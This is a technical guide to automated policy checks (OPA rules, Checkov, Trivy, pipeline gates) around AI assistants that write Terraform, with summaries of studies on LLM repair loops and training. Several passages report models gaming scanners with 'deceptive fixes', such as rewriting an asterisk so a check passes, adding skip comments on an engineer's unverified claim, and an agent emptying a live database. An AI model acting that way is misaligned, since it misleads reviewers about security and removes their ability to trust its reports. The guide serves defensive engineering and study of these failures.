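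> I don't recommend merging this yet. The file gives the database a public address and opens port 5432 to the whole internet. Whether strangers can connect depends on the subnets' routes and access lists, which aren't in this file. If only machines in your VPC need the database, you can set `publicly_accessible = false` and replace `0.0.0.0/0` with the VPC's address range. This blocks direct connections from the internet, whatever the routes are. If you need to keep the current settings, I can approve commit 4f2a91c once the network team confirms that none of the database's subnets has a route to an internet gateway. That approval would expire on January 15, 2027, or sooner if the file or those routes change. Could you also send me the security team's sign-off so I can check that it covers both the public address and the open port?

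## Automated policy checks that run alongside the model

An assistant may approve a change to an orders database because the engineer wrote "security has signed off". A program that checks the Terraform plan against written rules can still block the change, because it doesn't receive the engineer's statement.

### From a Terraform plan to a verdict

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that takes structured data and a set of rules and returns a decision. Engineers write the rules in OPA's own language, Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial from the project, shows how to check a plan with commands like these:

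```
terraform plan -out=tfplan.binary
terraform show -json tfplan.binary > tfplan.json
opa exec --decision terraform/orders/deny --bundle policy/ tfplan.json
```

The first command saves the plan. The second converts it to JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The third tests the JSON against the rules in the `policy` folder. For the running example, the relevant part of the JSON looks like this:

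```json
{
  "resource_changes": [
    {
      "address": "aws_security_group.orders_db",
      "type": "aws_security_group",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["create"],
        "after": {
          "ingress": [{
            "from_port": 5432, "to_port": 5432, "protocol": "tcp",
            "cidr_blocks": ["0.0.0.0/0"]
          }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
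      "type": "aws_db_instance",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["create"],
        "after": { "publicly_accessible": true }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, `resource_changes` has one entry for each resource, `actions` lists what Terraform will do to it, and `after` holds the settings it will have afterwards. Two short rules are enough to reject this plan:

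```rego
package terraform.orders

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_security_group"
  some entry in r.change.after.ingress
  entry.from_port <= 5432
  entry.to_port >= 5432
  "0.0.0.0/0" in entry.cidr_blocks
  msg := sprintf("%s opens port 5432 to the internet", [r.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
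  r.change.after.publicly_accessible == true
  msg := sprintf("%s has a public address", [r.address])
}
```

`input` is the JSON file, and `some r in` makes OPA try every entry in the list. If all the lines of a rule hold for an entry, OPA adds the message to a set called `deny`. The firewall rule works through the two resources as follows:

| Line | `aws_security_group.orders_db` | `aws_db_instance.orders` |
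|---|---|---|
| Type is `aws_security_group` | True | False, so OPA moves on |
| `from_port` is at most 5432 | True (5432) | |
| `to_port` is at least 5432 | True (5432) | |
| `cidr_blocks` includes 0.0.0.0/0 | True | |
| Result | Adds a message to `deny` | Adds nothing |

The database rule skips the security group and adds a second message for the database. If the engineer narrows the range to 10.0.0.0/16 and sets `publicly_accessible` to `false`, `deny` stays empty.

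OPA only returns the result, and the delivery pipeline has to act on it. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service for running Terraform, passes a plan if the result is empty and fails it otherwise. A team that builds its own pipeline has to add an option such as `--fail-non-empty` to the `opa exec` command, or the run will continue regardless of the result.

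Neither rule takes the chat as input, so saying "internal only" can't change the result, even if it's true. OPA would reject the same database in a network with no internet gateway. HCP Terraform does give OPA some text that people write, including a free-text message for each run and the tags on a workspace (the unit in which it manages one set of infrastructure). If a company wrote a rule that passed any run whose message contained "approved", anyone who could start a run could approve their own change.

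A faulty rule can pass every plan without raising an error. In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that this applies even to "not equal" comparisons. If an engineer misspells `publicly_accessible` in the database rule, the line is undefined, so the rule never adds its message. The firewall rule would still reject the running example, but a plan whose only fault was the public address would pass. If somebody copies the two rules into HCP Terraform unchanged, they would find no resources and pass every plan, because that service puts the plan under `input.plan` instead of `input`. To catch both mistakes, a test has to run the rules on the running example in the format the service uses and check for both messages, not just a rejection.

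Such tests matter more when a model writes the rules. *ARPaCCino* (2025) describes an agent that turns plain-language policies into Rego, checks infrastructure files against them and edits the files until they conform. If the agent misinterprets a policy, it can repeat the mistake in both the rule and the file. Models may also have learned outdated Rego. OPA 1.0 changed the syntax in December 2024, according to env0's *Open Policy Agent*, and HashiCorp's sample rule against 0.0.0.0/0 still uses the old form. Outdated syntax is the less dangerous problem because current versions of OPA report an error by default.

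### Four places for a check

A company can put the same rule, such as "no database may be open to the internet", in four places.

| Place | What the check reads | Who can switch it off | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The conversation, including the user's claims | Whoever can edit the instructions | Rules that the model overlooks or sets aside |
| A scanner the model can call | The files as written | The model, by not running it, and anyone who can add a comment that skips a rule | Settings that the scanner can't work out from the files |
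| A gate in the delivery pipeline | The Terraform plan | Policy administrators and people with permission to override | Changes that somebody makes outside the pipeline |
| Limits in the cloud account or cluster | Requests to change resources, or network traffic | Administrators of the account or cluster | Anything the limits allow |

Rules in the instructions can prevent a violation before the file exists, but the model may not follow them. Vargas and colleagues listed the scanners' rules in the request, and five of Claude's eight valid files for a network with two subnets and routing tables still failed Trivy's checks. The models kept leaving out traffic logs and restrictions on the default security group. Long lists of rules can also make it harder for a model to write a working file. The number of valid Gemini files in the comparison fell from 150 without security advice to 106 with the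 full list.

A scanner checks a configuration without relying on the model's judgment. Many assistants connect to scanners through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other programs. AWS Labs' *Terraform MCP Server* lets an assistant run the scanner Checkov. Girardi and Reina Fuente, in *Deploy real-time coding security validation by using an MCP server*, describe how to connect three scanners to assistants such as Kiro, Amazon Q Developer and Cline.

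With this arrangement, the model often decides whether and how to scan. Aqua Security's *Security That Speaks Your Language* advises users of the Trivy server to add a written instruction for the assistant to scan after every infrastructure change. If the model ignores the instruction, no scan runs. Glama's *RunCheckovScan*, the listing for a copy of the AWS server, shows that the caller chooses the folder and can limit the scan to particular rules. An assistant that requested only rules about storage buckets would get no findings for the orders database, and could truthfully report that Checkov had found nothing.

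AWS Labs advises developers to review every Checkov warning themselves, fix problems where possible instead of ignoring them, and document the reasons for any exception. It doesn't present the scan as an approval. Its *AWS Terraform MCP Server* also lists among its features "clear handoff points" between the assistant's work and the developer's deployment.

These documents describe what the tools do but don't measure how well they work. The nearest independent test is in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MACOG, divides the writing of a Terraform file among eight agents, including a security agent that runs OPA rules and scanners and reports violations for repair. With GPT-5, MACOG scored 74.02 out of 100 on the IaC-Eval benchmark, and 61.45 without the security agent.

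That score measures whether the file did what the request asked, so the drop doesn't show how many weaknesses the agent prevented. The figures also need confirmation, because the caption of the paper's main results table describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values". The researchers built their own system and didn't test the AWS or Aqua servers.

A pipeline gate runs whether or not the model calls it, but people can still override it. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in Terraform Enterprise*, which covers the self-hosted version of HCP Terraform, describes two enforcement levels for OPA rules. An advisory rule only displays a warning, while a mandatory rule stops the run unless the company allows overrides and someone with that permission lets it continue. In Sentinel, HashiCorp's older policy language, even a "hard mandatory" rule can be overridden if an administrator has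 allowed overrides for its policy set.

According to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*, overriding a failed policy affects only the current run. An administrator can also exclude a whole workspace from a set of policies, and that exclusion lasts until somebody removes it. If a company excludes its "test" workspace and an engineer later loads customer records there, those policies still won't apply.

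Limits set in the cloud account also apply to changes that bypass Terraform. AWS's VPC Block Public Access can block incoming internet traffic for a whole account in one region, whatever the route tables and security groups allow. The orders database would keep its public address and open firewall rule, but nobody could connect to it from the internet. An administrator would have to exclude the subnets of any public website, so somebody still has to judge which resources should be public. On Kubernetes, a program called an admission controller can reject requests to create or change resources, and it can use OPA to decide which ones to reject.

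### What rules miss

Terraform can't determine every setting before deployment. In OPA's tutorial, the plan for an ordinary server lists `associate_public_ip_address` as unknown. If the server's subnet assigns public addresses automatically, the server will get one, but a rule that checks for the value `true` won't find it and will pass the plan. In *JSON plan output data missing?*, a user on HashiCorp's forum described a similar gap. A server's disk settings, including whether the disk was encrypted, were missing from the JSON because Terraform could determine them only after applying the plan.

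HashiCorp lists unknown settings in a separate part of the JSON, `after_unknown`, so a rule can object to the missing information:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_instance"
  r.change.after_unknown.associate_public_ip_address == true
  msg := sprintf("%s: set associate_public_ip_address", [r.address])
}
```

This rule also rejects servers that would have been private anyway. Their owners can pass the check by adding `associate_public_ip_address = false`, which replaces an assumption about the subnet with an explicit setting.

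Conditionals cause trouble for scanners that read the source files. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform*, found this line in a public project:

```hcl
protocol = each.key == "443" ? "HTTPS" : "HTTP"
```

A condition in the Terraform file selects encrypted HTTPS for port 443 and unencrypted HTTP for any other port. The scanner Tfsec passed the file, while Checkov reported the possible use of HTTP. A Terraform plan contains the condition's result, so a rule could check the actual protocol for each port. A plan would also have shown the missing final snapshot in Vanta's database test. But each plan uses one set of variables, so a clean plan for `environment = "dev"` doesn't show that the production plan is safe.

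Rules that check Terraform plans can run only if Terraform can produce a plan. In the Brazilian study, it could not do so for 413 of the 2,132 valid files. In 346 of those cases, the model had declared a variable without giving it a value. A scanner can still check such files, but OPA can apply these rules only after somebody supplies the missing values.

Some risks come from a combination of resources. The two rules above check the firewall and the database separately, so they would reject a database with a public address even if its firewall admitted only one trusted supplier. A rule that rejects only the dangerous combination has to match each database to its firewall. The plan's settings don't contain that link for a new security group, because AWS assigns the group's identifier when it creates the group. The rule can instead use the `configuration` part of the JSON, which records that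 the database refers to `aws_security_group.orders_db`. This fails if another team's project creates the group, because the group's firewall rules then aren't in the plan.

Two plans that are harmless separately can also expose a resource together. For example, one plan might create an open database in a private subnet, and another team's plan might later add a gateway route there. OPA's tutorial suggests giving the rules more context, such as Terraform's state file and data from the AWS account. That would help catch such combinations, provided the data is current.

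Finally, a rule misses anything its author didn't name. The firewall rule above looks thorough, but an engineer could open the database's port to strangers in several ways without triggering it:

- With `protocol = "-1"`, which means all traffic, Terraform requires both port settings to be 0. The test that `to_port` is at least 5432 then fails.
- The ranges 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 together cover every IPv4 address, but neither matches the text "0.0.0.0/0".
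- IPv6 has its own setting, `ipv6_cidr_blocks`, which the rule doesn't read.
- Terraform can define the firewall rule as a separate resource, `aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule`, which has a different type.

An assistant that keeps editing a file until the check passes could find one of these gaps without intending to evade the rule. Established scanners cover more of these variants than a short homemade rule does. Some security advice can't be written as a Terraform rule. Verdet's team gives the example of a recommendation to manage users centrally across several AWS accounts, which depends on how the company sets up its accounts.

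### False alarms and 812 open-source projects

Verdet and colleagues ran Checkov and Tfsec on 812 public Terraform projects collected from GitHub between September 2022 and April 2023. They had matched industry guidelines to 287 Checkov policies and 180 Tfsec policies. Only 121 of these overlapped, so a company that uses just one scanner misses some of the other's rules.

For the policies that both scanners cover, the researchers compared 3,026 checks that both had made. The scanners disagreed on 326, or about 11%. The researchers examined 97 of the disagreements by hand and judged Checkov right in 81% of those.

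The paper's figures imply different false alarm rates for the two scanners. In the sample, Tfsec alone flagged a problem in 48 cases, and about 47 of those were false alarms. Checkov alone flagged a problem in 49 cases, and about 17 of those were false alarms. The sample includes only cases where the scanners disagreed, which leaves out any where both made the same mistake, so these numbers can't show how often either one is wrong overall. Tfsec's maker has since moved the tool's development to Trivy.

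If a third of a scanner's findings are wrong, engineers learn that skipping a rule is often right, and they may then ignore a valid finding.

The study's title refers to the "adoption of security policies", by which the researchers mean secure settings in the code. They didn't measure how many projects ran OPA or a scanner in their pipelines. For each project, they calculated the share of checks that passed:

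| Cloud provider | Projects | Median pass rate, Checkov | Median pass rate, Tfsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 401 | 71% | 49% |
| Azure | 137 | 50% | 50% |
| Google Cloud | 274 | 57% | 52% |

The typical AWS project failed about three in ten Checkov checks and half of the Tfsec checks. Most projects avoided the most obvious dangers. On Google Cloud, for example, 98.8% of Checkov's checks for unrestricted administrator rights passed. Logging and encryption of stored data were much less common on AWS. The researchers suggest that developers adopt a protection more readily when it takes one line than when it needs a new block, but they haven't tested this.

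A system can fail a check and still be protected. Google Cloud, for example, encrypts stored data by default. Some of the AWS results predate safer defaults for storage buckets. The sample also leaves out private company code, which may be better or worse.

### Exceptions

Companies need exceptions because rules can be wrong about a particular case. The quickest way to make one is often a comment in the file. Checkov skips its rule against public databases if the engineer adds this line:

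```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  #checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_17:Internal test network, security has signed off
  publicly_accessible = true
  # other settings omitted
}
```

`CKV_AWS_17` is the rule's identifier, and the text after it is the reason for skipping the rule. Checkov lists the rule as skipped and prints the reason, but it can't check whether the reason is true. The engineer's claim from the chat is now part of a comment in the file, and that comment turns off a check that was supposed to work regardless of the claim. A colleague or another assistant who reads the file later may take the comment as a record of the security team's decision.

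The OPA rules above would still reject the database, because a Terraform plan doesn't include comments. To grant an exception there, somebody has to change the rules or the data they use. A company can keep its exceptions in a file like this:

```json
{
  "exceptions": [{
    "rule": "public_database",
    "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
    "commit": "4f2a91c",
    "reason": "A supplier connects from outside until its VPN is ready",
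    "condition": "The firewall admits only the supplier's address",
    "requested_by": "orders team",
    "granted_by": "security team",
    "expires": "2027-01-15T00:00:00Z"
  }]
}
```

The entry covers one rule and one resource, so the open firewall still fails its own check. It also separates the person who wants the exception from the person who grants it. A small addition to the Rego file puts it into effect:

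```rego
excepted(address, rule) if {
  some e in data.exceptions
  e.address == address
  e.rule == rule
  time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

The engineer then adds the line `not excepted(r.address, "public_database")` to the database rule. After January 15, the exception expires automatically and the next run fails. Mistakes in the exception are also safer than mistakes in the rule itself. If somebody misspells `expires`, OPA finds no valid exception and blocks the change. In HCP Terraform, the rule can also compare the recorded commit with the run's commit, so the exception ends when the file changes. An expired exception doesn't remove public access from a database that is already running, so somebody still has to schedule that change.

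The person who grants an exception to a policy check should be responsible for the risk and shouldn't be the one who needs the change merged. For a public database, that usually means the security team or whoever is responsible for the data. A team lead could reasonably grant an exception for a missing cost label.

The assistant shouldn't grant its own exceptions to policy checks, even if the engineer tells it to. If its task is to make a check pass, it can skip the check with a one-line comment, while narrowing the firewall rule may require asking who needs access. The engineer's message is also the only evidence that the exception is justified, so giving that justification in the comment would present an unverified claim as fact. The assistant can still draft the exception request and list the evidence the security team would need.

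To enforce this, a company can keep the rules and exceptions in a repository that the assistant can't write to and require the security team to review any change there. The pipeline can also search each pull request for new skip comments and send any it finds to the same reviewers.

### The person who approves the plan

When a plan passes every rule, a person may still have to approve it. Approval helps only if the person reads the plan, which is less likely when approval requests are frequent.

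Research on browser warnings gives some idea of the problem. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and design may account for part of the difference. Engineers who review infrastructure know more than the average web user, but they see far more requests.

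Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. It does mean that users rarely have a reason to say no, which makes it easy to approve by habit.

One remedy is to ask for human review less often. Suppose one plan in 500 is dangerous. If a rule automatically approves the 475 most routine plans, a reviewer has to find the dangerous one among the remaining 25. This works only if the rule doesn't approve the dangerous plan.

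OPA's tutorial gives an example of such a rule. The rule assigns points to each change and approves the plan if the total is below 30 and no access permissions change. Creating a server adds 1 point, and deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100. The tutorial's sample plan, which creates one server and one such group, passes with 11 points, while a plan with three groups fails with 31.

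The rule assigns points only to servers and groups of servers, so it would give the public orders database a score of 0 and approve it without human review. Its check on access permissions also has a gap, because it matches only resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, and Terraform's types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. A role like the one in the Capital One breach would pass. The rule is a teaching example, but a company that copied it would have both problems. A safer version would list the changes that may pass automatically and send everything else to a person.

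Companies can also separate permission to plan from permission to apply. An assistant that can only plan may propose any change, but somebody else has to carry it out. HCP Terraform offers these as separate permissions, and HashiCorp's documentation includes a sample rule that rejects workspaces set to apply plans automatically. The pipeline should apply the saved plan file instead of making a new plan, so that only the approved changes take effect. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if another run has changed the state file since the plan was made.

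Letting an assistant run Terraform plans carries risk, because Terraform reads the state file to make a plan, and that file can contain database passwords in plain text. A Terraform file can also make Terraform run another program during planning. The assistant should therefore run plans on a machine with few other permissions, using credentials that can read the cloud account but not change it.

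If an agent has to apply changes itself, a rule can restrict what it does. In HCP Terraform, this one stops an agent's account from deleting anything:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
  input.run.created_by == "orders-agent"
  some r in input.plan.resource_changes
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("The agent may not delete %s", [r.address])
}
```

Terraform replaces some resources by deleting them and creating new ones. HashiCorp lists "delete" among the actions for these replacements, so the rule also stops an edit that would quietly replace the database with an empty one.

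The rule covers only changes that go through Terraform. The agent that emptied a live database through Prisma in July 2026 never made a Terraform plan, so no plan check would have stopped it. To prevent that kind of damage, the company has to limit what the agent's accounts can do. An access policy can block its cloud account from deleting databases, and its database login can lack permission to delete or empty tables.

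## Repair and training guided by scanner results

Many tools have the model fix files that fail a policy check. The model writes a file, a scanner reports which rules the file breaks, the model edits it, and the scanner runs again. This repeats until the scanner finds no violations or the model reaches a limit, such as five attempts.

Suppose a scanner reports two findings for the orders database, the public address and the unencrypted disk. The model sets `publicly_accessible = false` and `storage_encrypted = true`, the next report is clean, and the loop ends. But the firewall still allows traffic from any address (`0.0.0.0/0`), which the scanner missed because it checks firewall rules only for remote administration ports. Any machine in the VPC or on a linked network can still connect, and if somebody later restores the public address, anyone on the internet may be able to connect too.

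A user's claim can also end the repair loop without a fix. If the engineer dismisses a finding about a database because the network is internal, the model can add a skip comment, and the next report contains no failures even though the database is unchanged.

### How soon the loop stops helping

Most of the benefit of repair comes from the first rounds. In *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) returned errors and warnings to a model and found that the benefit of each round fell exponentially until further rounds brought no improvement.

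In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) found an even sharper cut-off, with models either solving a task after one retry or using up all their attempts. With feedback, GPT-4o passed 84.4% of the tasks and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 62.9%.

Some of the remaining failures were violations of policies written for OPA. When Jouini showed the model the text of those policies, it could fix 79% of these failures. In those cases, the model had only lacked information about the rule. A company that adds its own policies to the repair loop should therefore give the model the rule as well as the error message. However, a model that can read a rule can also satisfy its wording without achieving its purpose.

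### TerraProbe and deceptive fixes

*IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a paper on verifying repairs, cites a 94.3% success rate for LLMSecConfig, which combines Checkov with a language model to repair container configurations. The meaning of such a rate depends on what counts as a successful repair.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) checked repairs in five ways instead of one. It used 28 Terraform modules with a planted defect and 68 modules from public GitHub projects. Each model received the whole file, the name and location of one Checkov finding, and an instruction to fix only that finding with a minimal patch. The model had one attempt, so the experiment tests a single repair, not a repeated cycle of scanning and repair.

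The table shows the results for the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Layer | What the repair had to achieve | Passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkov no longer reports the targeted finding | 80 (83.3%) |
| 2 | Checkov reports no findings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| 3 | `terraform validate` accepts the file | 87 (90.6%) |
| 4 | Terraform produces a valid plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| 5 | The researchers can compare the plan with one from before the repair | 37 (38.5%) |

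GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired the same files with similar results, clearing the targeted finding in 89.6% and 87.5% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The two lowest figures in layers 1 to 4 are poor measures of repair quality. The prompt told the model to leave everything else alone, so a file with several problems would fail the full scan even after a perfect repair. Many of the GitHub modules also couldn't produce a plan before the repair, because Terraform couldn't load the components they needed in the test environment. Of the 68 GitHub modules, 14 reached the plan comparison, compared with 23 of the 28 modules with planted defects. When the researchers added supporting files, 45 of the 68 reached it.

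Reviewers then judged whether each comparable repair had removed the weakness. All 23 repairs of planted defects had. Among the 14 GitHub modules, the reviewers counted 3 genuine fixes, 1 failed repair and 10 deceptive fixes (71.4%). The researchers call a fix deceptive if it clears the scanner's finding but leaves the weakness. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive, which the researchers could not observe. They counted 9 deceptive fixes out of 14 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

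An invented example shows how such a repair could work. Suppose a rule rejects any access policy whose resource is a lone asterisk, and a model makes this change:

```diff
 statement {
   actions   = ["s3:GetObject"]
-  resources = ["*"]
+  resources = ["arn:aws:s3:::*"]
 }
```

The new value is a resource address, so it passes the rule. But the address ends in an asterisk and matches every file in every bucket, so the role can read as much as before. A reviewer who looked only at the scanner report would think the model had narrowed the permissions.

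The 71.4% is a rough estimate even for the models tested, because it represents 10 of only 14 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. Those 14 cases were also the modules that happened to work without supporting files. The reviewers judged 31 cases from the run with supporting files and found 28 genuine fixes, 3 failed repairs and no deceptive fixes. Exactly 31 modules became comparable only in that run. If those are the same 31, then 10 of the 45 comparable repairs were deceptive, or 22%.

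### The rule behind nine of the ten cases

Nine of the main model's ten deceptive fixes involved one Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against access policies that apply to every resource. They report that the model moved the asterisk, which stands for "every resource", to a place that Checkov does not check. They rate eight of the nine cases as critical.

However, Checkov's own index gives CKV2_AWS_11 a different purpose, which is to ensure "VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". Flow logs record the traffic that passes through a network. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* documents a similarly numbered, low-severity rule, APPSEC2_AWS_11, which also concerns flow logs.

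A rule about flow logs doesn't check access policies for asterisks, so moving an asterisk can't satisfy it. The researchers may have recorded the wrong identifier for a rule on permissions, or the model may have correctly added the missing flow logs. Flow logs often need an access role to write to AWS's log service, and a model could easily give that role access to every resource. The plan would then contain an asterisk and Checkov might report a new finding, but the repair would still have fixed the original problem, with overly broad access as a side effect. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes did add a new finding, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

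Those new findings also contradict the paper's statement that every deceptive fix passed all five layers, since layer 2 allows no findings. Other figures are inconsistent too. The reported percentages imply about 41 comparable repairs for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude, but the reviewers judged 37 for each. The paper also reports that 85.7% of Claude's deceptive fixes added a finding, which isn't possible with eight fixes. Until somebody checks the nine cases against the original files, the 71.4% figure is not a sound basis for claims about how often models satisfy a scanner without fixing the problem.

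Alsaid and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Low and colleagues, in which GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of the alarms raised by the scanner Checkov. Of those apparent successes, 20.4% either failed validation or didn't fix the actual misconfiguration.

The researchers propose flagging any repair that increases the number of findings. This would have flagged nine of the main model's ten deceptive fixes, but also 10 of its 23 genuine repairs of planted defects. They also propose searching the Terraform plan for access policies that still apply to every resource. Finally, they suggest telling the model what a rule is meant to prevent, because their prompt gave only the rule's name. They haven't tested whether this explanation reduces deceptive fixes.

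### Protections lost during repair

A model that fixes one finding can also undo a protection the file already had. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, looked for such losses in 5,968 timelines. Each timeline contains a model's first draft for one request, followed by up to five repaired versions.

The requests came from the 458 tasks in IaC-Eval, and the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. `terraform validate` checked the syntax of each version, Checkov checked its security, and the model received a summary of the errors. The researchers tracked 30 Checkov rules and recorded a regression when a rule passed in one version and failed in the next.

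This is harder to count than it seems, because one rule can apply to several resources. The researchers therefore used two methods. The standard count includes any rule that at least one resource passed before the repair and at least one resource failed afterwards. The strict count requires every relevant resource to pass before and fail afterwards. For a file with two storage buckets and a rule that requires encryption, the methods work like this:

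| Before the repair | After the repair | Standard count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets pass | Both fail | Regression | Regression |
| Both buckets pass | One passes, one fails | Regression | Not counted |
| One passes, one fails | The same | Regression | Not counted |

In the middle row, one bucket has lost its encryption, but the strict count doesn't include this loss. The standard count includes a regression in the last row, although nothing has changed there.

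| Measure | Standard count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with a regression, out of 5,968 | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Repairs with a regression, out of 4,440 | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |

The share of repairs is more useful than the share of timelines to someone who runs such a loop. There were fewer comparable repairs than timelines, so many timelines had no repair in which the researchers could have seen a loss.

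Agyekum and Santos defend 3.3% as the conservative figure but call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. It could be too low because it leaves out partial losses, or too high because, as they acknowledge, neighbouring versions in some timelines may come from separate attempts at the same task. A protection would then seem to disappear even though no repair had removed it.

#### When the losses happen

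By the standard count, 22.8% of first repairs caused a regression. The rate rose to 26.6% for second repairs and 29.5% for third repairs, then fell to 20.8% for fifth repairs. About 37% of the lost checks passed again later in the same timeline, usually after the next repair. But in 28.5% of all timelines, at least one rule switched back and forth between passing and failing.

On average, files passed 73.2% of checks as first drafts, 83.1% after three repairs, 83.4% after four and 82.6% after five. The researchers therefore recommend stopping after three. This advice is weaker than it looks because the averages cover different files. Repairs stopped once a file passed every check, so the later averages increasingly describe the files that were hardest to fix. The number of files checked fell from 3,151 after one repair to 1,029 after five. Some of the drop between the fourth and fifth repairs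 may reflect that selection rather than damage from the fifth repair.

Earlier studies often hid these losses by reporting the best score a file had reached so far, which can't fall. A company can similarly save every version and keep the best one instead of the last. A version with fewer findings isn't necessarily better, because one of them may be more serious.

#### Which prompts the models received

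All the prompts asked for secure Terraform, including encryption and narrow permissions, but they gave the model different kinds of help. The ranges in the table cover three settings for the randomness of the model's output.

| Help in the prompt | Timelines with a regression, standard count |
|---|---|
| None beyond the security instructions | 11.6–15.5% |
| Three worked examples | 11.6–12.9% |
| Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning | 8.2–9.6% |
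| Retrieved documentation, Gemini | 1.9–4.7% |
| Retrieved documentation, Mistral | 32.6–41.2% |

Differences between the models may explain why step-by-step reasoning seems to do better than plain examples in the table. The researchers' logs identify the model only for prompts with retrieved documentation. Among the other timelines whose model the researchers could still determine, Gemini wrote 79% of those with reasoning, 73% of those with plain examples and 46% of those with neither. Gemini had far fewer regressions than Mistral when both used retrieved documentation, so a larger share of Gemini files could produce the same ranking even if the prompts made no difference.

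The strict count gives a very different result. Neither model had a regression in the 2,226 timelines with retrieved documentation, while the regression rate for the other prompts was 4–6%. Agyekum and Santos suggest that documentation keeps individual protections stable. But all 194 timelines with a strict regression come from the groups with less complete logs, so a difference in record-keeping could explain some of the gap.

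#### Large rewrites and small edits

Repairs with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 lines for the others. The researchers' program attributed 79% of the regressions to restructuring, in which the model adds, removes or replaces whole resources, but nobody checked the program's labels by hand. The program checked for restructuring before it checked for deleted security settings, so a repair that restructured resources and also deleted security settings counts as restructuring.

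Still, because large rewrites are linked to lost protections, the loop could, as a precaution, tell the model which checks already pass and ask it to edit only the failing parts. Khan and colleagues designed MACOG, their system of eight agents, to turn each error into a minimal edit for this reason, though their main score doesn't show whether it preserves protections. Agyekum and Santos haven't tested their proposals either, and they warn that newer models may restructure files less than the two they studied.

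Adding a scanner does not always prevent security losses. In an experiment on application code, cited by Agyekum and Santos, Chen and colleagues required each revision to pass a security scanner, and the rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. A scanner can block the weaknesses it recognises, but the model can still introduce others.

### Training on scanner results

A repair loop improves one file without changing the model. Researchers have also used security rules to improve the first draft, either by training the model on scanner results or by putting the rules in the prompt.

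#### TerraFormer

TerraFormer is a 14-billion-parameter model for writing and changing Terraform files. *IaC-Guard-V* describes TerraFormer's training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

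TerraFormer uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes four versions of the orders database configuration, which pass 40%, 60%, 60% and 80% of the checks. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points. The worst version therefore has an advantage of −1.4, the middle two have 0, and the best has +1.4. Training makes the model less likely to write files like the worst version and more likely to write ones like the best.

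The training calculation uses only the score, so if the best version passed more checks because it rewrote an asterisk as a longer address, training would encourage that trick as strongly as a real improvement. A repair loop can produce a deceptive fix in one file, but training could lead the model to produce such fixes regularly.

According to *IaC-Guard-V*, TerraFormer outperformed models 50 times its size on correctness and security compliance. Agyekum and Santos cite a gain of 15.94% on IaC-Eval, which doesn't measure security. The security evidence consists of policy compliance scores, the same kind of signal that guided the training. *IaC-Guard-V* also notes that the evaluation didn't analyze regressions.

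#### GenSIaC

Li and colleagues created GenSIaC to teach models to point out weaknesses. They ran GLITCH, the rule-based scanner described in the section on reviews, on public Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts and selected 11,000 with at least one weakness. They made 22,000 training examples from these scripts, half for writing files and half for reviewing them.

For the writing examples, GPT-4 turned each script into a request, either brief or detailed. The desired answer was the original script plus a comment wherever GLITCH had reported a weakness. For the reviewing examples, the model received the script and had to add the comments. The researchers then fine-tuned CodeLlama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

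The table gives F1 scores for the nine kinds of weakness that GLITCH detects.

| Task | CodeLlama-13B before training | After training | GPT-4 without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out weaknesses while writing | 0.276 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| Point out weaknesses while reviewing | 0.303 | 0.858 | 0.592 |

These scores measure warnings, not secure files. The trained model still writes the unsafe setting and puts a comment above it, in this style:

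```yaml
- name: Create the orders user
  community.postgresql.postgresql_user:
    name: orders_admin
    # Security smell! Hard-coded secret
    password: "admin@123"
```

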